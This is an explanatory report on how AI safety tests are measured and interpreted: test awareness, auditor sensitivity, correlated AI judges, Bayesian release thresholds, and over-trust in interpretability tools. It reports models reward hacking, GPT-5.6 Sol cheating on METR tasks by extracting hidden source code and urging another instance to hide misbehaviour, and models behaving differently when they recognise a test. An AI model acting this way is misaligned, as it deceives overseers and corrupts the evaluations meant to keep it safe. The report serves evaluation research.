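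The researchers then tested whether interpretability tools could predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. They tried ten probes, many readings from the Jacobian Lens (which translates activations into words) and activation oracles. All three tools did best with activations recorded just before the model began to reason. At that point, the median AUROC across four benchmarks was 0.66 for the best probe, 0.72 for the best Jacobian Lens reading and 0.63 for the best activation oracle. On one benchmark, none of the three did clearly better than guessing. The study used a single model, whose sign responded mostly to exam-like questions and much less to suspicious requests. But Donnelly and colleagues consider this an easy case because exam-like questions are conspicuous cues, and it is hard to see why the tools would do better on subtle ones.

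It is less clear how much awareness of being tested changes behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments in which steering a model's awareness altered its safety-relevant behaviour, in directions that varied between models. They also cite Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed statements of awareness in the reasoning of open models and saw at most small effects on the answers. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing internal signs of awareness in that model modestly increased some misaligned behaviour. Small average effects are only partly reassuring, because a clean result is supposed to rule out the unusual case in which a model behaves well because it is being watched. OpenAI's training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation, and *The Evaluation Differential* raises the possibility that some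 of the apparent improvement came from models getting better at recognising the test.

### How the measuring procedure shapes the result

Measurements of awareness depend partly on details that have nothing to do with the model, such as the wording of the question. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the likely motivation behind an interaction, it labelled almost none of the transcripts from two work-like benchmarks as tests, but when they asked where the same transcripts came from, it labelled nearly 90 percent or more of them that way. Questions that worked well for one model sometimes worked poorly for another, and using a fixed set of questions lowered some models' AUROC by up to 0.08, which is about as large as many of the differences between models.

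The source of the "real" conversations mattered too. Models from all three commercial families rated Claude Opus 4.5's conversations as the least test-like, and which model was in the transcript accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in ratings. A tester could therefore change which model appears most aware of being tested by changing which model's conversations are used for comparison. Li and colleagues recommend using conversations from the same family as the model under test, and offer a statistical correction for when there are too few.

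Tests for misbehaviour can be at least as sensitive. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, October 2026) examines Petri, an open-source package from Anthropic in which one AI model audits another. The auditor invents a scenario, plays the user and simulates the tools. The target model responds, and a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour in question. Slater and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 as auditors and Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash as targets, with about 20 audits for each combination. Before the audits, they gave the auditors either nothing extra, a real software project as inspiration, or transcripts of the target's performance on a related benchmark.

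The extra material had its clearest effect on reward hacking, which in this study meant using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible coding task. These are the average scores.

| Auditor and target | Nothing extra | Software project | Benchmark transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok auditing DeepSeek | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
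| Grok auditing Grok | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

A developer who ran only the first version with GPT-5.6 Sol would have seen scores near the bottom of the scale and might reasonably have called both targets clean. The same targets look much worse with another auditor, or with the same auditor and different reading material.

The transcripts had little to do with the increase. They came with the abstract of the paper describing the benchmark, and when Slater and colleagues supplied only the abstract, most of the increase remained. The abstract probably gave the auditor a better idea of what reward hacking looks like and how to provoke it. When the researchers repeated the experiment with instructions from an earlier study, the transcripts no longer raised the scores, according to their judges, though a library of real software still lowered them for three of the four pairs. The researchers found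 no consistent effect on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful instructions.

The highest score is not necessarily the true one. The software project may have lowered scores by limiting the scenarios the auditor came up with, in which case the low scores mean the audits missed problems. It may also have made the scenarios more realistic, so that the target took the work more seriously and cheated less, as it might in real use. Slater and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. For Grok's audits, the judges rated the scenarios as more realistic when the auditor had the project, which fits the second explanation without ruling out the first. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditor models before relying on any one configuration.

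### Who keeps score, and by what rule

Many of these tests use one AI model to grade another, and the two often come from the same developer. Related models may share some training data and the same company's idea of good behaviour, so the judge may accept the same poor excuses that the tested model produces. Suppose a judge misses 20 percent of bad transcripts. Adding a second judge with the same miss rate but unrelated errors would reduce the share that both miss to 4 percent. If the second judge makes exactly the same errors, the share stays at 20 percent, and the judges' agreement makes the result look better confirmed than it is.

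Researchers have mostly looked for favouritism, and recent models show little of it. *Section 4b*, another summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, describes a test of whether Claude models give a transcript a higher score when told that Claude wrote it. Haiku 4.5 did so measurably, while Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview shifted their scores by less than 0.2 points out of 10. When Li and colleagues had six models judge whether conversations were tests, the average ratings for a judge's own family and for other families differed by only 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. These results do not measure shared blind spots, since an impartial judge could still overlook the same kinds of deception as other models in its family.

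Using judge models from different developers should help. When Anthropic compared models from several developers, it averaged the scores of a Claude, a Gemini and a GPT judge. Slater and colleagues chose three judges from model families that did not appear elsewhere in their study. Judges from different companies can still share errors, and checking a sample of transcripts by hand is the most direct way to find out whether they do.

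A competent judge still needs a rule for what counts as success, and the choice of rule can determine the result. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR estimates it from over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. On some of these tasks, the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies, such as extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more of this cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same standard set-up.

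METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, but this removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities.

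METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating had been detected, because if OpenAI's monitoring and METR's tests could catch fairly open misbehaviour, they would probably also catch something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. But METR says it could become more worried if a future model showed far fewer faults, because the model might have learned to hide them. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another instance of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR thinks an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether a model with fewer visible faults is behaving better or hiding its misbehaviour better, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

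## How much an imperfect test should change a release decision

Whether a released model causes harm depends partly on luck, so outcomes are a poor guide to whether the developer decided well. Decision theorists instead judge a choice by its expected loss, which is the loss from each possible outcome multiplied by that outcome's probability, summed over all outcomes. A choice is good if no other choice had a lower expected loss given the evidence available at the time.

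*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies this standard to people who take advice from AI systems. It compares their actual performance with two benchmarks: the best a rational person could do without looking at the evidence in each case, and the best that person could do by using the evidence perfectly. The difference between the benchmarks is the most the evidence could be worth. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) uses the same benchmarks to value information about a prediction's uncertainty.

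An invented example shows what the standard implies for a release. A developer has a model that is either safe or dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 1,000 units, and withholding a safe one causes a loss of 30, mostly in revenue and benefit to users. The other two outcomes cause no loss. The developer also has a tool that raises an alarm on 60 percent of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and 10 percent of safe ones (its false positive rate). These rates are per model, not per reply. A sensitivity of 60 percent is slightly higher than the best average success rate that Sheshadri and colleagues measured in their auditing games.

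### The release threshold

Call the probability that the model is dangerous p. Releasing it has an expected loss of 1,000p, and withholding it has an expected loss of 30(1 − p). The two are equal when p = 30/1,030, or 2.9 percent. Below that figure the developer should release, and above it she should withhold. In general, if releasing a dangerous model costs D and withholding a safe one costs W, the threshold is

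p* = W / (D + W).

She needs to decide that one error is about 33 times as bad as the other, but she doesn't need to measure the harm from either in dollars or lives, because only the ratio matters.

Doctors have used this kind of reasoning since 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer described the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. A doctor may treat for malaria even when it is not very likely, because delay can kill, but will want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy.

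### Reading a clean result

Before running the tool, the developer needs a prior, which is her estimate of p based on everything else she knows. Suppose it is 5 percent. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 50 would be dangerous and 950 safe. The tool would clear 20 of the dangerous models (40 percent of 50) and 855 of the safe ones (90 percent of 950). Of the 875 cleared models, 20 would be dangerous, so the probability that a model with a clean result is dangerous is 20/875, or 2.3 percent. That is below the threshold, so she should release.

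This calculation is Bayes' rule. With s for sensitivity and f for the false positive rate, it reads

P(dangerous given clean) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

The rule is simpler in odds, the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety. The odds after a clean result are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio

(1 − s) / (1 − f),

which compares how often dangerous and safe models get a clean result. Here it is 0.4/0.9, or 0.44, so a clean result cuts the odds of danger by slightly more than half, whatever they were beforehand. An alarm multiplies them by s/f, which is 6. This tool's alarms are therefore much stronger evidence than its clean results.

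Eliminating false alarms would lower the likelihood ratio of a clean result only from 0.44 to 0.40. To make a clean result persuasive, the developer has to raise the test's sensitivity, which is harder to measure than the false-alarm rate because measuring it requires dangerous models to test on.

If the prior probability of danger is 10 percent, the same clean result lowers it only to 4.7 percent, so the developer should still withhold the model.

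### What the result is worth

A test can be informative and still have no value for a particular decision. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the value of a signal S as the reduction in expected loss that it makes possible:

v(S) = (lowest expected loss without S) − (lowest expected loss with S).

This can never be negative, because someone who uses the signal optimally can always ignore it.

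At the 5 percent prior, the developer would withhold the model without the tool, with an expected loss of 0.95 × 30 = 28.5. With the tool, she releases after a clean result and withholds after an alarm. Dangerous models that the tool misses contribute 0.05 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 20 to her expected loss, and safe models that she withholds contribute 0.95 × 0.1 × 30 = 2.85. The total is 22.85, so the tool is worth about 5.7 units. She would do better without it if running it added more than that to her losses.

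At the 10 percent prior, she withholds the model after either result. Her expected loss is 27 with or without the tool, so the tool's value is zero.

The tool can also change the decision in the other direction. With a prior of 2 percent, the developer would release without any test, at an expected loss of 20. An alarm would raise the probability of danger to 10.9 percent and stop the release, so using the tool cuts the expected loss to 10.9. The tool is most valuable when the prior is at the threshold, because the developer is then least sure whether to release.

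This tool can change the decision only if the prior is between roughly 0.5 and 6.3 percent, the values at which an alarm and a clean result, respectively, would bring the probability exactly to the threshold. Below 0.5 percent, even an alarm would not justify withholding the model, and above 6.3 percent, even a clean result would not justify releasing it. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes the same two limits in medicine, where a doctor should order a test only if the probability of disease falls between them.

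A less careful reader might take a clean result as proof of safety and release whenever the tool finds nothing. At the 10 percent prior, this raises the expected loss from 27 without the tool to 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 30 = 42.7. Amin and colleagues split the effect of any such aid into the value of its information and a penalty for misusing it. Here the value is zero, and the penalty is the full increase of 15.7.

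At the 5 percent prior, the same misunderstanding does no harm. A reader who takes a clean result as proof of safety and one who calculates a remaining risk of 2.3 percent would both release the model, with the same expected loss. Guo and colleagues recommend measuring over-reliance by the payoff it loses, because errors of the same kind can lead to very different losses. Even so, an organisation that over-trusts clean results on several low-risk models without harm may do the same with a riskier one.

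A test's value also depends on whether anyone can act on the result. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a company's evaluation of its AI agents in which findings arrived every fortnight, but the production system changed only three times during the study. The paper takes this as a sign that the capacity to make repairs was scarcer than information, though it notes that bundling changes together would produce the same pattern. If a launch will go ahead whatever the tests find, the tests have no value for the release decision, though they might still help with later repairs.

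### Adding another tool

At the 10 percent prior, one clean result was not enough. How much a second tool with the same sensitivity and false positive rate would help depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first, as with a pair of AI judges.

If the two tools' errors are independent, both miss a dangerous model 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent of the time, and both clear a safe model 81 percent of the time. Two clean results lower the probability of danger to 2.1 percent, which is low enough to permit release. Using both tools reduces the expected loss from 27 to 21.1, although neither tool alone would reduce it. Amin and colleagues give a medical example of the same effect. A disease affects one person in a thousand, and a test for it catches 70 percent of cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of healthy people. After one positive result, the chance of disease is 6.5 percent. After two independent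 positive results, it is 83.1 percent.

If the tools make identical errors, the probability of danger stays at 4.7 percent. A developer who multiplies the likelihood ratios anyway gets 2.1 percent and releases. Her expected loss is 42.7, the same as for the reader who took a single clean result as proof.

Real tools will usually fall in between. If ρ is the correlation between the tools' errors, both tools miss a dangerous model with probability (1 − s)² + ρs(1 − s), and both clear a safe one with probability (1 − f)² + ρf(1 − f). *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) recommends trying several values when the true correlation is unknown. The figures below do this for the invented example, using the same ρ for dangerous and safe models.

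| Correlation between errors | Probability of danger after two clean results | Decision (threshold 2.91%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.15% | release |
| 0.25 | 2.85% | release |
| 0.5 | 3.51% | withhold |
| 0.75 | 4.13% | withhold |
| 1 | 4.71% | withhold |

The decision changes at a correlation of about 0.27, so even fairly modest overlap removes the benefit.

Fanshawe and colleagues use data on a stool test for bowel cancer to show how misleading it can be to assume that errors are independent. The test detected 9 of 10 cancers the first time. If errors were independent, testing everyone twice should have raised the sensitivity from 90 to 99 percent, but it stayed at 90 percent because the repeat test missed the same patient. Ten cancers are far too few for a precise estimate, but the mechanism is general. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when tests tend to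 agree, the later test is less sensitive among the people the earlier one cleared, which is the group where it was supposed to catch missed cases.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found this problem in AI models that judge other models' outputs. They gave the judges pairs of answers for which people had already established which answer was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91 to 93 percent of the time on the main dataset. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. In the invented example, a correlation of 0.56 would leave a 3.7 percent probability of danger after two clean results, which is too high for release. Picking the better of two answers is a different task from recognising a dangerous model, so this calculation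 illustrates how large the effect could be but does not measure how release tools behave.

Hossain and colleagues summarise the overlap as an effective number of judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). The three frontier judges provide about as much independent evidence as 1.4 judges, and a panel of ten smaller open models about as much as 3.5. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. The errors of frontier judges from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, against 0.40 for three models from Google's Gemini family. That weakens the case for the mixed panels that both Anthropic and Slater and colleagues used, as a protection against shared blind spots. Adding five small open models to six frontier ones did double the effective number, from 1.9 to 3.8. But more independent evidence does not guarantee a better answer, since the larger panel's majority verdict was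 slightly less accurate than that of the three frontier judges from different companies (91.5 against 93.3 percent).

The overlap in errors may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even after controlling for whether the same company had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found a similar trend, which harder questions did not seem to explain.

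A developer who wants independent evidence should therefore look for tools that draw on different information. Amin and colleagues measure redundancy as the share of a new signal's clues that the decision-maker already has. If an interpretability tool mostly recovers what is visible in the transcript, as seemed to happen in Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, it adds little to a competent reading of the transcript, however accurate it looks alone.

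### Training until the tool stops complaining

Suppose the tool raises an alarm, and the developer retrains the model until the alarm goes away. The retraining might have removed the danger, or it might have removed only what the tool was detecting. In the second case, the tool's measured sensitivity no longer applies, because it was measured on models that hadn't been trained to pass. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimise for it.

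If retraining lowers the sensitivity from 0.6 to 0.3 and changes nothing else, a clean result reduces the probability of danger only from 5 percent to 3.9 percent, and the developer should withhold the model. If she still assumes a sensitivity of 0.6 and releases after a clean result, her expected loss is 37.9, compared with 28.5 without the tool.

How a developer gets to a passing model also matters. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety, imagines a list of training ideas of which only 10 percent produce an aligned model. A test passes 90 percent of aligned models and fails 90 percent of misaligned ones. If the developer uses the test only to select models, discarding each one that fails and trying a different idea, the first model to pass has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. If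 she instead makes passing the test part of the training objective, and misaligned models need only a tiny adjustment to pass, the post argues that the chance probably falls back to about 10 percent. The post presents this second figure as an intuition about how training works, not a mathematical result.

A reply on the same site, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that training on a test can also make models safer. The odds of danger after a clean result are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, and retraining can change both. In the invented example, the developer can still release at a sensitivity of 0.3 if retraining has also made about a quarter of the dangerous models safe, lowering the prior from 5 percent to 3.7 percent or less. The prior would have to fall to 2.9 percent to restore the original 2.3 percent risk after a clean result. The objection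 is mathematically correct, but the developer needs separate evidence that the danger has fallen, because the test she trained on cannot provide it.

Discarding failed models also has a weakness, which the reply raises too. Successive models from one company are seldom independent attempts, since they share data, methods and staff, so each failure is evidence of a problem with the whole approach. Suppose the developer thinks her method is equally likely to produce dangerous models 1 percent or 9 percent of the time, an average of 5 percent. Three alarms in a row make the 9 percent rate considerably more likely and raise her prior for the fourth model to 6.8 percent. After a clean result, that model would still have a 3.1 percent probability of being dangerous, so she should withhold it, even though the same result on her first model would have justified release.

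Error rates can shift even when nobody is trying to pass a test. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* reports on a lie detector that flagged many honest replies when the data used to train the model differed from the data used to build the detector. A higher false positive rate also makes a clean result weaker evidence of safety. If the false positive rate in the invented example rose to 50 percent with the sensitivity unchanged, a clean result would lower the probability of danger only from the 5 percent prior to 4.0 percent.

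### Deciding without agreed numbers

Real developers do not have the numbers in this example. There is no agreed prior for whether a new frontier model is dangerous, and people inside one company may differ by a factor of ten or more. The losses to be weighed include money, convenience and possible deaths, and they fall on different people. Even with decades of patient data, medicine has no consensus on the best way to set a treatment threshold, according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*. Developers can estimate a test's error rates on planted flaws, but these may be easier to find than natural ones.

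In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify confidence in part of a safety case about cyber misuse, and found no standard guidelines for doing so. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. One of their methods adds up the doubts about each component to get the maximum possible doubt about the whole. By this method, 95 percent confidence overall requires about 99.3 percent confidence in each component. Multiplying the probabilities, which assumes the components are independent, gives nearly the same requirement. The methods diverge when the components are weaker. In one illustration, multiplying gave 20 percent confidence overall and adding up the doubts gave zero.

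Even without agreed inputs, a developer can use Bayes' rule to calculate how sensitive the tool would have to be for a clean result to justify release. The answers below use the example's costs and a 10 percent false positive rate.

| Prior probability of danger | Sensitivity needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 49% |
| 10% | 76% |
| 20% | 89% |
| 50% | 97% |

Colleagues who disagree about the prior can then check whether their disagreement affects the decision. If their estimates range from 3 to 5 percent and they all accept that the tool catches at least half of dangerous models, a clean result permits release under every estimate. Disagreement about losses can matter as much. If releasing a dangerous model caused a loss of 10,000 units instead of 1,000, the sensitivity required at the 5 percent prior would rise from 49 to 95 percent.

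Alternatively, she can give every uncertain input a range and compare the worst cases. Suppose the prior is between 2 and 10 percent and the sensitivity is between 0.3 and 0.6. After a clean result, the probability of danger is between 0.9 and 8.0 percent. The worst expected loss is about 80 from releasing and just under 30 from withholding, so a developer who wants to limit the worst case should withhold. But this rule effectively lets whoever proposes the widest range make the decision. A single colleague who thinks a 50 percent prior is possible could block almost any release, so people need to give reasons for the ends of their ranges as well as the middle.

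Ranges also show which further measurements would be useful. If the tool's 60 percent sensitivity came from finding 6 of 10 planted flaws, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 26 to 88 percent. The true sensitivity could then be above or below the 49 percent needed for a clean result to justify release at the 5 percent prior. Finding 60 of 100 would narrow the interval to about 50 to 70 percent, just above that threshold. A clean result would then justify release if the tool caught natural flaws as often as planted ones, which the developer would have to establish separately.

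## How users come to treat an approximate tool as complete

The developer in the invented example knew how often her tool missed dangerous models and allowed for it. Real users often don't know a tool's limits, or learn them and then stop thinking about them. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied this by giving data scientists an interpretability tool and a model trained on faulty data. In a later survey, they also asked how ready the model was to deploy. The models were much simpler than a language model and used 1994 census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

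### Two tools and six problems

Each participant used one of two tools. The first displays a generalised additive model (GAM), which is simple enough to draw. A GAM gives a person a separate score for each feature, such as age or education, and adds the scores up:

score = b + f₁(age) + f₂(education) + f₃(hours worked) + …

Each f can be a complicated curve, but it depends on only one feature, so the tool can plot it on an ordinary chart.

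The second tool, SHAP, explains models that are too complicated to draw. It takes one prediction and divides the credit for it among the features, using a rule from game theory. Suppose a model gives the average person a 20 percent chance of a high income. Knowing a particular person's age raises this to 30 percent, knowing their education raises it to 40, and knowing both raises it to 60. If age is added first, it contributes 10 points and education contributes another 30. If education is added first, each contributes 20. SHAP averages over the possible orders, so age gets 15 points of credit and education gets 25, which together account for the whole 40-point rise.

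Both tools describe the model rather than the world. A high score for a particular age means the model relies on that age, possibly because of a mistake in the data. A user who understands this can use the tools to find such mistakes.

Kaur and colleagues interviewed six data scientists about problems they often faced at work, then built six of these problems into an exercise. The researchers recorded eleven people at a large technology company as they worked through the exercise with a printed tutorial on their tool.

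| Problem | How it appeared in the exercise | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | Age changed to 38 for a tenth of high earners, causing a spike in predictions at 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Three names for the same kind of federal job | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Education recorded twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours grouped into four wide bands | 3 of 11 |
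| Outdated data | A question about whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples | A request to improve the model by studying 20 of its errors | 8 of 11 |

The researchers scored generously, counting any expression of confusion or suspicion, or any wish for more testing, as noticing a problem. They still report that participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems (the counts in the table give 2.6). The questions pointed fairly directly to the two problems that most people noticed. The other four were hidden in the data, and participants noticed them in 11 out of 44 chances. Yet participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7, and that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0.

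### Judging whether to deploy

For the survey, Kaur and colleagues used responses from 197 people with machine learning experience. Respondents saw the same data, models and tools, but received ready-made results instead of exploring for themselves. The researchers also asked them what the chart axes meant.

Every chart had an axis showing the score, which is the amount a feature contributed to a prediction. Even after a tutorial, only 5.6 percent of participants described this axis accurately on charts explaining a single prediction, and only 1.9 percent did so on each of the other two kinds of chart. About half did not understand it at all, and they often mistook the score for the model's prediction or the person's actual income group.

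Participants then rated how ready the model was for deployment, on a scale from 1 to 7. About 18 percent gave a low rating and 14 percent were neutral, so roughly two thirds considered it more ready than not. Few of them mentioned any suspicion about the data, the model or the tool.

Nearly half of the participants had unknowingly seen scrambled charts. The researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important, and vice versa. People who saw these charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they were paying some attention to the charts' contents. But their deployment ratings and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable did not differ significantly from those of people who saw the real charts. The scrambled charts apparently made people doubt the model but not the tool, even though it was the tool's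 output that the researchers had altered.

The deployment result may mean that the charts reassured people almost regardless of their content. It may also mean that many people hardly used the charts when they rated the model, so scrambling them made little difference. Most participants explained their high ratings by intuition and past experience, which gives the second interpretation some support. One said that the performance figures looked good and that they would deploy the model and see whether it worked. A survey of this size could also have missed a small effect. Bad explanations did not prevent favourable ratings, but it is unclear how much the tool contributed to those ratings.

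Experience helped somewhat. People who had used machine learning for longer, and people who answered factual questions about the charts more accurately, gave lower deployment ratings. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the associations with experience were weak (its correlation with confidence in the model was −0.27, for example). The pattern also had clear exceptions. One person with two months of experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years saw no red flags in a set of scrambled charts.

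GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users and found the work less demanding. They were also more sceptical of the model when their charts were scrambled, which suggests that easy-to-read explanations don't necessarily make people more credulous.

Every participant in the study had a tool, so the study cannot show that the tools made anyone's decision worse. People without a tool might have noticed even fewer problems or given even higher ratings. The data was a table of named features, which is very different from a language model's activations, and both tools predate activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders. Participants also knew that nobody would deploy the model based on their judgment.

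### Why people trust the output too much

Participants in Kaur and colleagues' study explained their reasoning in their own words, and their answers suggest several distinct causes of over-trust. The researchers do not say how common each cause was, so the answers show that each exists but not how much it matters.

One cause is the appeal of charts. A participant in the recorded sessions noticed that the age of 38 had an unusually strong effect on predicted income. "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it," the participant said, and concluded that it made sense. The effect was one of the planted mistakes, and the participant accepted it because it was on the chart. The same person said that seeing inside a model was new and increased their trust. Many participants also overlooked that different charts used different scales, so they misjudged how much each feature contributed.

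Some participants also trusted the tools because both were free to download and widely used. One reasoned that a public tool "must be doing something right". Another admitted to not fully understanding what the SHAP values were, but assumed that the makers of such a popular tool had a reason for showing them. Wide use is some evidence that a tool is good for something, but little evidence that it suits a particular question, especially if most other users also adopted it because it was popular.

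People can also make up a story to fit almost any output. One participant saw that the model predicted higher incomes for widowed people and decided this was correct because they were more likely to inherit assets. Another, who was looking at scrambled charts, gave a plausible account of an educated, married, full-time worker with a high income and said that it made "actual sense". If a person can explain a false output as easily as a true one, seeming sensible is very weak evidence that an explanation is right.

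People more easily make up a story about a tool's output when it agrees with what they already believe, a tendency known as confirmation bias. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) reports how doctors and computer science students responded to explanations of a model. The students tended to trust explanations that were faithful to the model, while the doctors tended to trust those that matched their prior knowledge. The researchers suggest that the doctors judged whether an explanation sounded medically right without first checking whether it described the model.

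This result need not conflict with Kaur and colleagues' finding that experienced people were more cautious, because the two studies concern different kinds of experience. Kaur and colleagues measured experience with machine learning, which should help people understand a tool. The doctors were experts in the subject of the model's predictions. A safety researcher who examines a model for deception may have both kinds of experience. She probably knows a good deal about how interpretability tools fail, but may also have a firm idea of what deception should look like and too readily accept an explanation that matches it.

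Finally, people overestimate what tools can do. When Kaur and colleagues asked participants how they would use the charts at work, some gave realistic answers, such as finding out which features mattered most. Others said they would use them to check automatically for social bias or unfair outcomes, which neither tool could do. Someone who believed this might take a chart without warnings to mean that the model had passed a fairness test that never took place.

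High expectations can also lead people to use a tool too little. Two of the eleven people in the recorded sessions were disappointed and lost confidence in their tools. One was confused about how SHAP calculated its scores and wanted to go back and check every answer. The confusion was justified, and this reaction was arguably healthier than that of colleagues who were equally confused but carried on.

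### Explanations that hide the problem

The tools in the income study were meant only to describe the model. An explanation can do more damage if it leaves out what a user would object to. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) measured how much such an omission affected the trust of 41 law students. The model predicted whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. It used race and gender, the two features the students had earlier said a bail model should most clearly leave out.

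Each student saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations of the model, and then said whether they would trust it enough to deploy it. Only 9.1 percent of those who saw the actual rules said yes, as did 10 percent of those who saw an explanation that mentioned race and gender. When the explanation left out both features, 70 percent said yes. The figure rose to 88 percent when the explanation also included two features the students considered relevant, past jail terms and past failures to appear in court.

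The groups had only about ten students each, so the percentages are imprecise, but the difference is too large for chance alone to explain. In their written reasons, the students also mainly cited whether race and gender appeared. All of them had read beforehand that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

Each misleading explanation still matched the model's predictions for at least 97 percent of defendants in a test set. The explanations could do this without mentioning race because other facts about a defendant carry much of the same information. So an explanation can predict nearly everything a model does and still be wrong about why the model does it, and a high accuracy figure may make the approver more confident in the wrong reason.

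Huang and Hooker argue that company boards are exposed to the same danger. In work on insurance pricing, they found that a chart could show a model as neutral with respect to age while the prices it set for real customers stayed largely the same. They point out that a board that approves a model because of such a chart has not necessarily approved of the prices. They did not study how board members respond to these charts, so this is a plausible argument rather than a measured result.

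### How caveats disappear before a decision

So far, the same person has read the tool's output and judged the model. In a large company, different people usually do these two jobs, and they communicate through summaries.

The imaginary deception detector missed a fifth of deceptive replies in conversation and did not work at all while the model was using software. A researcher might write: "The detector raised no alarms in 300 conversations. It misses about 20 percent of deceptive replies, and we have not covered software work." A team leader with twenty tests to summarise might shorten this to "no deception detected in 300 conversations". In a one-page table for the approver, the entry might become "Deception: no concerns". Nobody has lied, and each person had a reasonable motive for being brief, but the approver can no longer see that the detector examined only part of the model's work.

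People also read too much precision into published results. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 (the length of task it completes half of the time) at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a METR note (2026), one of the original research's main authors wrote that the "true" value could be 3.5 or 6.5 hours for all they knew, and complained that many people overstate the precision of these figures.

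Readers also forget what the figure measures. It does not mean that a model can work alone for five hours or that a manager can safely give it any five-hour job. The original tasks were mostly software and research, and when researchers applied the method to tasks that involve using a computer by sight, time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. Thompson quotes another member of METR's staff, Sydney Von Arx, who also thinks people read too much into the graph. These are the impressions of people who work on the measure, and apparently nobody has counted how many readers misunderstand it. Still, METR had published the interval with the estimate.

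Losing the interval could change a decision. Suppose a company required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above eight hours. An executive who read only "about five hours" would think the model was clearly below the limit, but the interval would show that METR's evidence could not settle whether it was.

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 is a well-documented case in which uncertainty about an analysis did not reach the people in charge. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off and struck the left wing. Engineers on the Debris Assessment Team estimated the damage with a modelling tool called Crater. They used it well outside the conditions in which it had been checked against real impacts, and the engineer who ran it had used it only twice before. Crater indicated dangerous damage, but the team believed that it tended to exaggerate and used their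 own judgement to conclude that the damage was acceptable.

The team was not very confident in this conclusion and asked for images of the wing to reduce the uncertainty, but nobody passed the request on. *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) reports that the uncertainty shrank as the analysis made its way to the mission's managers, who took it as confirmation that the damage was insignificant. Engineers at one briefing believed that the managers had focused on the answer rather than its large uncertainties. The shuttle broke up during re-entry.

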